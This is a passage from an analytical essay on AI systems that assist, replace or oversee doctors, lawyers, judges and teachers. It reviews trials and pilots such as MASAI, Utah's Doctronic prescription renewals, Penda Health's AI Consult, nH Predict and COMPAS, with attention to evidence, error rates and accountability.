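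Researchers can still test parts of legal work when nobody knows the right result. They can check whether each cited case exists and supports the point. They can also change a fact that ought to be irrelevant, as Spamann and Klöhn did with the defendant's character, and see whether the decision changes. This can show that a decision rested on a bad reason. But the test only works if lawyers agree that the fact is irrelevant, and a model could pass it by deciding every case in the same wrong way.

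### Are people owed a human hearing?

Many people think a litigant is entitled to a human judge even if AI would decide the case more accurately. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) studied how widespread this view is. In two experiments, ordinary people rated legal proceedings as less fair when an AI decided the case than when a human did.

The gap narrowed when the litigant could speak at a hearing before the AI, and when people could understand how the AI had reached its decision. Enough of these improvements might close it. People seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and to consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether an AI could understand a litigant's point of view mattered less. The gap may be smaller today, because the experiments predate ChatGPT and people's expectations of AI have changed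 a great deal since then.

But a procedure can feel fair without being fair. A litigant might be satisfied with an AI hearing even if nothing she said could change the result. And if people have a right to a human judge, that right doesn't depend on how many of them would accept a machine.

Anyone arguing for such a right has to explain what a human judge provides besides a good decision. One answer is that a human judge gives the real reasons for the decision. Posner points out that an AI can write plausible legal arguments, but nobody can be sure those arguments produced its decision. The same is true of the judges in the war crimes experiment, who wrote about precedent while responding to the defendant's character, so a litigant cannot rely on either a human judge or an AI to give honest reasons.

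Another, probably better, answer is that the public has some control over human judges. Voters or their representatives choose them, higher courts correct them by name, and they live among the people their rulings affect. In the sequel to *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept judgment by a machine they cannot influence through appointments. This matters most in close cases, where the law doesn't settle the outcome and somebody has to choose. Posner told his audience that he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

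The case for a human judge is much weaker when the law is clear and little is at stake. A builder who is owed £900 might prefer an AI's ruling this week to a judge's in eighteen months, especially if the wait would keep him from paying his own suppliers. People may first get that choice in private arbitration, because the parties can agree in advance on who decides, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed an AI platform. That agreement means less when a company puts an arbitration clause in a contract that its customers never read.

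A legal system could also let AI decide first and allow either side to ask for a human judge afterwards. That would preserve the right to a human hearing for those who want one, provided that asking costs little and the judge hears the case from the beginning. If the judge only has ten minutes to read the AI's opinion and sign it, the AI will in effect still have decided the case.

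## AI working in place of professionals

In most of these experiments, the AI's answer didn't affect anyone's treatment or court case. A few systems now decide real cases that a doctor or lawyer would once have decided, though fewer than advertised. The oldest and best-tested of them determines only whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist.

### IDx-DR and the diabetic eye test

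Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness before the patient notices symptoms. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but many patients miss them. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets patients have the test at their family doctor's office. An assistant photographs both eyes, and the software produces a recommendation either to see a specialist or to repeat the test in a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in 2018, the first device it had allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, founded the company that developed it.

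Abràmoff and colleagues tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites and published the results in 2018. An independent reading centre used wider photographs and retinal scans, which the software did not use, to judge who was ill. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Both rates exceeded targets the researchers had set in advance.

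At those rates, a clinic that tested 1,000 patients, 100 of them with the disease, would detect about 87 of the 100 cases. It would also send about 94 healthy people to a specialist and tell 13 people with the disease to come back in a year. Those 13 would be worse off only if they would otherwise have gone to an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either the AI test at their usual clinic or a referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 22 percent of the referral group. Part of that gap arose because the AI group was tested on the spot. But 16 of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result then saw a specialist. If those figures held for 100 patients with the disease, about 56 would reach a specialist after the AI test and 22 after a referral alone, even though the AI misses some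 cases.

Few clinics took up the test at first. Wu and colleagues counted about 15,000 American insurance claims for this kind of software between 2018 and mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Use has probably grown since, but a clinic still has to buy a camera, train somebody to use it and get an insurer to pay.

### MASAI and the second radiologist

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed two readers. The radiologists who ran the trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

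Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **False alarms** | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| **Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

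The final results added the third row. Finding more cancers at screening is not always good, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Cancers that appear between screenings are more worrying, because either radiologists missed them or they grew quickly. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase these cancers by more than 20 percent, and it succeeded. The real effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces them.

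Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, when they would have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help to distinguish these two groups.

MASAI is still the strongest evidence for any system discussed here, because it compared AI with normal practice and followed what happened to the women. It supports replacing the second radiologist for most mammograms but not the first, because a radiologist still read every image, often with the help of the software's marks. The number of readings fell by 44 percent, but a hospital's radiologist hours might fall by a different amount.

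### Utah's sandbox

Utah has gone further than Sweden, because its pilot is meant to reach a stage where no doctor reviews most cases. In January 2026 an AI service called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions there in a regulatory sandbox, where the state waives some rules so that a company can try a product under supervision. The patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the software checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new one or change the treatment.

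Doctronic set out its case in a proposal attached to its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary-care doctors in at least some areas. Patients who run out of a medicine may stop taking it, and doctors spend hours on renewals that they often approve without any contact with the patient. The last point is the company's best, because software that asks about side effects might be more careful than a doctor who renews a drug after a glance at a screen. Supporters writing in The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) added that the list of drugs leaves out riskier ones, such as narcotics, stimulants and injectables.

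The company's evidence came from 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone, in which its scientists found that the AI's treatment plans matched the doctors' in 99.2 percent of cases. This doesn't show how well the system renews prescriptions, which is a different task. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. He called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

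The company's chief executive and the heads of the state's AI office and licensing division signed the contract in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't waive a rule without the agreement of whichever agency regulates the industry. Perrone reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, Zach Boyd, who runs the AI office, claimed meta-expertise more openly than officials usually do. He said that his department sets and changes who does what in medicine all the time, and that "this is actually our core expertise".

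Under the contract, the licensing division won't pursue Doctronic for practising without a licence. It also won't discipline a doctor for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI authorised, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A patient may therefore see a doctor's name on a prescription even though that doctor never considered the case.

### The licensing board's objection

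Members of the state's medical licensing board learned about the programme after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven of them asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without these checks, patients could stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

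The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and it included many of their suggestions. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the department told reporters that the objections seemed "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law had not required it to consult the board.

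The officials were right about the pilot as it stood in April, but the board was objecting to what it would become. A good safety record with a doctor approving every renewal can't show what will happen when no doctor does. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, told Perrone that such opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping the work, but blood thinners are dangerous for a patient with an ulcer regardless of the board's motives.

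The state has since given doctors a larger role. It set up a working group with the board. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, lists several clinicians on a new advisory group. Officials took at least one drug off the list and asked the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. The board can now influence those pilots before they start but still can't veto them.

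### Removing the doctor in stages

In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot that goes beyond renewals. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that an app from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who have never seen a doctor about it, from $4.99 a month. The app uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose from treatments the company has approved in advance. It offers only creams and similar products, and doesn't treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the stages of review, which resemble Doctronic's.

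| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out** | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | First 100 patients |
| **A doctor reviews prescriptions afterwards** | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients, reviewed daily |
| **A doctor reviews a sample** | All later requests | All later patients, reviewed weekly |

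For now, a doctor checks every acne prescription and the AI assists. From the 101st patient on, the AI will work in the doctor's place. Reviewing prescriptions afterwards can still protect a patient if the doctor looks soon enough to stop a harmful drug. Reviewing only a sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, because doctors who check one renewal in twenty will miss about 95 percent of the bad ones.

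Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check only 10 percent of cases then, which would be a much weaker safeguard than checking all 1,000. The pilot was still in its first stage seven months after the launch. Its original twelve-month term ended in October 2026, but the contract allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in November.

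Utah's sandbox is growing quickly. The state has cleared Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Two more pilots, for renewals and for pelvic-floor exercises, had not begun by early October. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, considers most of Doctronic's drugs low-risk but worries about "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use leads to much larger ones. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, which it initially left out for safety. Utah went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it start new ones in nine months, and Doctronic had not yet shown that it could safely renew them alone.

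### How often Doctronic is wrong

Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor, for example because the patient needed a new blood test. Doctors thought 31 percent of those referrals were too cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state welcomed the caution because an unnecessary referral takes up some of a patient's time, while a bad renewal could injure the patient.

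The company says that doctors agreed with 97 percent of the AI's renewals. The first doctor approved 91 out of 100 and wanted more information about the other nine. A second doctor reviewed those nine and agreed with the AI on about six, so at least one doctor approved in 97 cases. The second doctor apparently didn't review the 91 the first had approved. If the second doctor had questioned 9 percent of those, both doctors would have approved only about 83.

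The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained newer figures, which cover January to September. Nonalgorithmic reports that patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The rest may include requests for drugs that aren't on the list, requests that patients abandoned, and requests that the AI referred to a doctor. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both doctors disagreed with the AI over safety. If doctors reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, the rate is a little over 2 percent. At that rate, a service that issued 100,000 renewals a year without a doctor would issue more than 2,000 that two doctors would both have stopped.

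These are disagreements, not injuries. The company reports no adverse events, and about three months after the launch the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements up to then as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But doctors were approving renewals before they went out, so the record partly reflects the doctors' work. Even if the AI had sent all 600 alone and nobody had come to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 200. Some injuries would also go unreported, because a patient who starts bleeding will go to an emergency department whose staff may never have heard of Doctronic.

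The reviewing doctors also judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered, so they could catch a bad conclusion but couldn't easily tell if the patient had left something out. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine who found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They warned that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". The woman on lisinopril may not know that her last potassium test was fourteen months ago, and if the software only asks whether her tests are up to date, she may say yes in good faith.

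In May the state's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' existing records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the information available in the pilot with what doctors normally have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair comparison, since a doctor at a telehealth company may not see the woman's records either. The state's later presentation to the licensing board lists better access to records among the improvements to the pilot.

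A patient who is harmed may have trouble getting compensation. Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and its contract with the state leaves patients' legal remedies in place. But according to the same researchers, the company's terms of service cap damages, require arbitration and deny any doctor-patient relationship. The state also excused Doctronic from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. A patient might need that record to prove what she told the software.

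Nolla's published evidence is even thinner. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its treatment recommendations in real cases, which again measures only agreement. Mild acne is a sensible place to start, since the wrong cream will seldom do lasting damage. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may count as a medical device, in which case it might need the FDA's permission, and a state sandbox can't waive federal law.

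### Law firms without lawyers

Lawyers have had fewer cases of AI replacing professionals to debate. In 2025, England's Solicitors Regulation Authority approved Garfield AI as a law firm that works through AI. Garfield, co-founded by a former litigation lawyer, helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 by writing reminders, formal demands and court papers. A reminder costs as little as £2, so it can be worth chasing a debt that no solicitor would take on. The regulator required that the client approve each step and that named solicitors answer for whatever the system produced. It also barred the software from proposing case law, an area where language models were especially likely to invent things.

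In June 2026 Garfield had its first widely reported court victory (*Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court*, Computer Weekly, 2026). The firm's software prepares documents but does not argue cases, so a person has to speak at any hearing. Under the conditions of the firm's approval, the client has to supply the facts and authorise each step, and a solicitor remains responsible. A single win is also weak evidence of the documents' quality, because many creditors win when the money is plainly owed or the debtor never replies. A better measure would be the share of the money owed to them that Garfield's clients recover, compared with similar businesses that fill in the forms themselves.

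In 2025 the same regulator authorised Lawfairy, which calls itself a technology-only law firm. For £149 it tells people which British visa or nationality route suits them. It reaches its conclusions by following rules that people wrote as decision paths, much like Richard Susskind's 1988 program, and generative AI only helps with the interface. The written rules make its reasoning easy to check, but somebody has to update them whenever the law changes.

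Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, describes the first consumer case completed by the law firm Lawfairy. A Swiss man, "Tony", found out that his immigration adviser had prepared his application in the wrong visa category. Lawfairy's software identified the right category and explained why. On the same day, the firm introduced him to a human solicitor, who found further problems, corrected the application and got it approved.

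The software did better than a paid human adviser in this case, and Tony learned his legal position for much less than most lawyers would charge. But Lawfairy, labelled a technology-only firm, needed a solicitor from another firm for its first success. Its founder calls it "a new layer between the public and the legal profession", which is more accurate than "technology-only". Lawfairy replaces the first consultation and leaves the rest to the 12 law firms and several solicitors on its referral panel. This account also comes from the company, and one satisfied client can't show how often the software misdirects people.

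Other new firms call themselves "AI-native" but keep lawyers in charge. At Crosby, an American firm that reviews commercial contracts, AI does much of the reading and drafting, and the firm's lawyers check the work before the client gets it. Crosby is still a law firm, but a faster one, which fits the Susskinds' future of more efficient professionals. Its clients are mostly companies that already had lawyers.

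Some of the boldest claims have come from providers that no legal regulator supervises. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and sold help with parking fines, demand letters and other legal documents. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's, and of employing no lawyers to check it. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. Its customers did use it in place of a lawyer, but it had no evidence that the replacement worked.

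A client can see through much of this marketing by asking who would catch a mistake before she relied on the answer. At Crosby, a lawyer should catch it. With Lawfairy's £149 assessment, perhaps nobody would unless she then hired a solicitor. With Doctronic, it depends on the stage of the pilot, and patients may not know which stage they are in.

### What a pilot without a control group can show

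Doctronic saves patients money and time. It charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors, and it is open at three in the morning. Its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew a second or third drug. That suggests they find it convenient, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have gone without their medication. Usage figures don't distinguish people who have a good doctor but dislike waiting on the phone from people who live two hours from a clinic. The state's AI office acknowledged early on that it had no robust evidence of benefits, and planned to measure most of them in later stages.

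A pilot without a control group can still reveal gross failures, such as software that renews a drug the patient is allergic to. It can also show how often the AI asks for help, how often doctors disagree with it, and whether patients can use it at all. The Utah pilot also led officials to remove a drug and reconsider which records the AI should have access to.

But it can't show whether patients are better or worse off than they would have been with human doctors. Even if two doctors had concerns about 2 percent of the AI's renewals, they might have concerns about 5 percent of human doctors' renewals. Utah could find out cheaply by mixing several hundred human doctors' renewals with the AI's and having reviewers judge them without knowing which were which. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians are now checking Doctronic's figures, and they could do this review.

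To learn how the AI affects patients' health, the state would need a trial more like MASAI. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, asks for studies that follow patients forward in time and count prescribing errors, drug interactions and adverse events. Utah could randomly assign people who request a renewal either to the AI or to a prompt call from a doctor. Serious harm is rare, so the trial would need many more patients than the 2,317 requests Doctronic received in nine months could provide. If 4 in 1,000 people were seriously harmed after a doctor's renewal and 6 in 1,000 after the AI's, the state would need about 20,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

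A trial would need far fewer patients to detect more common problems. If 30 percent of the doctors' patients and 40 percent of the AI's were overdue for a blood test six months later, about 350 people in each group would probably be enough to show the difference. The state could also count the days each patient went without medicine, which is the problem Doctronic set out to solve. A trial of that size was feasible in the pilot's first year and would have tested both the company's promise and the licensing board's fear.

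## Software placed over professionals

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, has run the kind of trial that Utah has not. Its software reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns her if she seems to be making a mistake, but doesn't replace anybody. Employers, insurers and courts have put other software over teachers, doctors and judges, sometimes with the professional's job at stake.

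### AI Consult in Kenya

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year in practice instead of a medical degree. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinical officers the first version of AI Consult. They had to press a button to get its advice, and did so in only about 60 percent of visits. The second version runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the record. It returns green for no concerns, yellow for advice she can open or ignore, and red for a possible danger. A red alert includes a reason and a suggested action. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to change her decision.

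Penda's clinical staff wrote the instructions, using Kenyan guidelines, and changed them after watching clinicians work. An early version raised red alerts for gaps in a patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' work too drastically, so Penda made the software more lenient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given AI Consult to half of the clinicians. Independent doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. For every 100 visits, between five and six fewer had a diagnostic error and about seven fewer had a treatment error. The reviewing doctors still found a treatment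 error in roughly half of the visits where clinicians had the software.

These doctors saw only the notes, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. Treatment errors fell by 22 percent when GPT-4.1 did the rating, compared with 13 percent when the doctors did. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger fall may be because the clinicians had an AI checking their notes as they wrote.

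Patients noticed little difference. About a week later, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Patients' behaviour is also a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who got inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment than those who got only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted.

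The software's red alerts were only advice, and at first clinicians often ignored them. Penda's managers then pressed clinicians to act on them. Each clinician was told how many of her visits ended with a red alert unresolved and how she ranked against her colleagues, and coaches followed up. The share of visits that ended this way fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. The fall in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance in the first month, and became clear only after this campaign started.

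Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) ran a later trial without the pressure, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a patient who came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the software and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the software, but the result was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

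Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI Consult. They also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92 percent. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20 percent of those cases and not at all in 23 percent. The trial may therefore have tested good advice that clinicians often did not fully follow. Another possibility is that most patients at such clinics recover with either of two reasonable plans.

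The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect, and it could easily miss rare benefits. In Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect and says that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". The software costs about four cents per patient, less than the clinics saved on antibiotics, so even a small benefit would make it worth having.

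### Houston's secret formula

Houston's school district also scored its teachers with software, but they couldn't see why they got a particular score. The district bought a value-added formula called EVAAS from the software company SAS. The formula predicts each pupil's test score from earlier ones. If a teacher's pupils score higher than predicted on average, the teacher gets a high score.

There is a good case for using software to evaluate teachers. Principals tend to rate nearly all of their teachers as satisfactory, which doesn't help a child in a bad teacher's class. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, three economists who had not taught the classes they studied, found in 2014 that pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores were more likely to attend college and earned more as adults.

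A formula that is informative about thousands of teachers can still be unreliable about any one of them. Suppose pupils' results vary by about 15 points around their predictions for reasons unrelated to the teacher, such as illness or a noisy exam room. The average for a class of 25 will then vary by about 3 points (15/√25) for the same reasons. If teachers' real effects also vary by about 3 points, luck accounts for half of the variation in teachers' scores with one year of data, and a quarter with three years.

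Houston used the scores to decide which teachers to keep. In 2012 it set a goal of retaining no more than 15 percent of those it rated ineffective. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. SAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an error in one teacher's score, because rerunning the analysis would be expensive and could change everyone else's.

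In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, because they had no real way to check the scores that threatened their jobs. He rejected their argument that the formula was too inaccurate to use, because the law let a public employer use a crude measure. The district settled that October, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test and paying $237,000 towards legal fees.

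The ruling doesn't show that EVAAS was wrong about these teachers. Nobody outside SAS could tell whether its scores were right, which would have been just as much of a problem for a principal who wanted to rely on a good one.

### nH Predict and the length of a stay

Houston's teachers knew that a formula was scoring them, but families suing UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, allege that it let software cut off care while promising that clinicians would decide. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount to cover an older person, so the insurer keeps less of that money with each extra day of care it approves.

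NaviHealth, a company UnitedHealth owns, developed the software, nH Predict. It compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care she should need after leaving hospital (Potter 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old with a broken leg and ankle, got about 19 days of rehabilitation before coverage stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

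A prediction like this might show a family what to expect, or reveal that a nursing home keeps everybody longer than necessary. But internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1 percent is about five hours. No forecast of how an old man's leg will heal is that precise, so a target like this makes staff treat the forecast as an instruction.

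The complaint says that about 90 percent of denials were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Those who appeal may have the strongest cases, so the first figure should not be treated as the software's error rate, though it often is. The second figure matters more. At these rates, 20 of every 10,000 patients denied would appeal and 18 would win. If even a tenth of the other denials were wrong, about 1,000 people would have lost care they were entitled to, and the insurer would have kept the money.

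UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict only guides discussions about care and doesn't decide coverage. The case now depends largely on whether this is true. The remaining claims concern whether the insurer honoured its plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The families can therefore win without proving that the software predicted badly. Chipman and Graham (2026) say in *AI in insurance coverage decisions* that the court allowed the families to demand internal documents because the case focuses on the insurer's promises.

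The court refused to limit the first stage of the search for evidence to the named patients. In March 2026 it granted all or part of the families' requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). In May it reset the deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families could sue on behalf of everyone affected. By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Nearly three years after the families sued, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

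### WISeR and contractors who keep a share

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors directly, rarely required doctors to get approval before treating patients. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must get approval for services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests, and the government encourages them to use AI.

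Doctors' incentives are the best argument for the WISeR pilot. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, opposes WISeR but acknowledges its rationale that paying doctors for each service can encourage them to order too many. A pain specialist paid for every injection has a financial interest in judging the next one necessary.

But the companies doing the reviews aren't neutral either. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that they receive a percentage of the savings. The rules require a clinician to review every denial. They also reduce a company's pay if its quality scores are poor, and take back its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.

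The last safeguard is weak because patients appeal few refusals. In Medicare Advantage, they appealed only about 12 percent in 2023 and won more than 80 percent of those appeals, according to Potter. Suppose a company receives 10 percent of the savings and earns $200 by wrongly refusing a $2,000 procedure. At those rates, it would lose the $200 about one time in ten, so a wrong refusal would still be worth about $180 on average, while a correct approval would earn it nothing. The other safeguards may outweigh this, but only if the company cares more about its quality score than about the $180.

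The pilot started badly. In February the government told Genzeon, the contractor in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, though the company had agreed to answer within three days. The contractor in Arizona had sent no decision letters at all, and doctors in Washington complained of blank or incomplete letters. Doctors who don't receive the reasons for a decision can't contest them. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes, while the Arizona company blamed a rushed start. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone.

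The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain these letters and about 1,000 pages of earlier records. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the earlier records show widespread delays and include reports of harm to patients. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

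*Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports on a study of medical records in which patients in the six states had 15 percent fewer steroid injections in the first half of the year than trends elsewhere would predict. Use of the other services fell by nearly 20 percent. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The researchers don't know whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

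The fall is also weak evidence about the AI. Some doctors may have stopped asking for injections because the forms weren't worth the trouble, and a slow human reviewer could have had the same effect. The government could learn more by having independent pain specialists judge a random sample of requests, without telling them which ones the contractors had refused.

Congress is divided over the pilot. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* on a vote in the House to cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering the pilot's repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents could use the next spending bill to stop WISeR. Otherwise it will run until the end of 2031.

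### Warnings to Chinese judges

In China, court leaders use software to check judges, and money is less obviously the motive. The Supreme People's Court wants judges to decide similar cases alike, and since 2020 has required them to look up similar cases before deciding certain kinds of dispute. Some courts have added software that compares a judge's draft ruling with past ones and warns if it differs greatly from them. In a theft case, for example, the software might extract the value of the goods, the defendant's record and whether he confessed. If the judge drafts a three-year sentence and similar thieves got about one year, the software flags it. In some courts, the warning also goes to the judge's superiors.

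This could help a defendant whose judge is careless, inexperienced or corrupt. It could also discourage a judge from giving an unusual sentence when she has noticed something the software doesn't record, for example that the thief was stealing medicine for his mother. She may be able to explain this to her superior, but a normal sentence needs no explanation. If many judges choose the normal sentence for that reason, their rulings enter the database and the usual range narrows. The software will then flag smaller departures, even though nobody has decided that the earlier variation was wrong.

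The consequences for a judge who overrides the software are disputed. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2022 that judges had to explain in writing why they rejected the software's advice. That December, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that AI may only assist judges, who remain responsible for their rulings. Such guidance protects a judge's independence only if her superiors don't hold the software's warnings against her.

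In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), Stern, Liebman and colleagues describe the software as a way both to make rulings consistent and to let court leaders watch their judges. The same alert serves both purposes, so they are hard to separate. Much of the public information about these systems comes from the courts and their suppliers, so it is difficult to tell how often judges change a ruling after a warning, or whether the new ruling is better.

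### Risk scores and the judges who ignored them

American judges have had more freedom to disregard software. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a sentencing judge's use of COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high risk scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that it was unfair that he could check the answers that went into his scores but not how the company had weighted them.

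The court upheld the sentence in 2016. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. It also required written warnings to judges about the tool's secrecy and possible racial bias. These limits are hard to enforce, because a judge who has seen the words "high risk" can nearly always find another reason for a long sentence. Corrections departments had also used COMPAS to plan treatment and supervision, which is a different task from choosing a fair punishment.

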